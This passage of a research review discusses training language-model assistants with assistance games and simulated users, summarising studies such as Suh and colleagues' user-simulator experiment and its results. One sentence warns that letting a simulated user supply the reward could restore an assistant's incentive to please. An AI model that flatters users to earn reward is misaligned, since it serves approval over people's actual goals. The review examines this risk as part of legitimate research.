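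Simulating several users before every reply also takes time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, speed up goal inference by training small models to do it in a single pass. They reward a model for proposing goals that make a person's observed actions likely, and a planner or another language model estimates that likelihood. This training needs no labels of what the person wanted, but the trained model inherits the estimator's assumptions about how people act.

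### Training language models on assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing RLHF with an assistance game played in conversation, but they leave this to future work. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) have since tried something close to this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters in conversations with simulated users. Each simulated user had a goal that the assistant could not see, and two other language models that could see the goal scored the conversation.

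The team varied only the simulated user. One version was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned version to the untrained assistant 58% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing version to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. On an automated benchmark, enlarging the fine-tuned version from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68% to 75%, while enlarging the role-playing version brought no clear gain.

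This is good evidence for the data view within a framework that came from theory. Laidlaw's proposal treats fine-tuning on real conversations as optional, but without it, the assistant in this experiment improved little with real users. Once the human model had learned from people's behaviour, it also improved with scale, as Sutton would have expected.

Other experiments are also small. Dai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to identify the user's task in as few turns as possible. It improved but still did worse than people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. In one version, the simulated user supplied the reward, which could restore the incentive to please that assistance games were meant to remove. There seems to be no published example of a large commercial assistant trained on an assistance game, although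 companies disclose little about their training.

Suh's simulated users got their goals from a language model that read real conversations and summarised what each user was trying to achieve. In Minecraft, the researchers had chosen the goal themselves and could check every block against it. But if one of Suh's summaries confuses what someone asked for with what she wanted, training will reward the assistant for serving the wrong goal.
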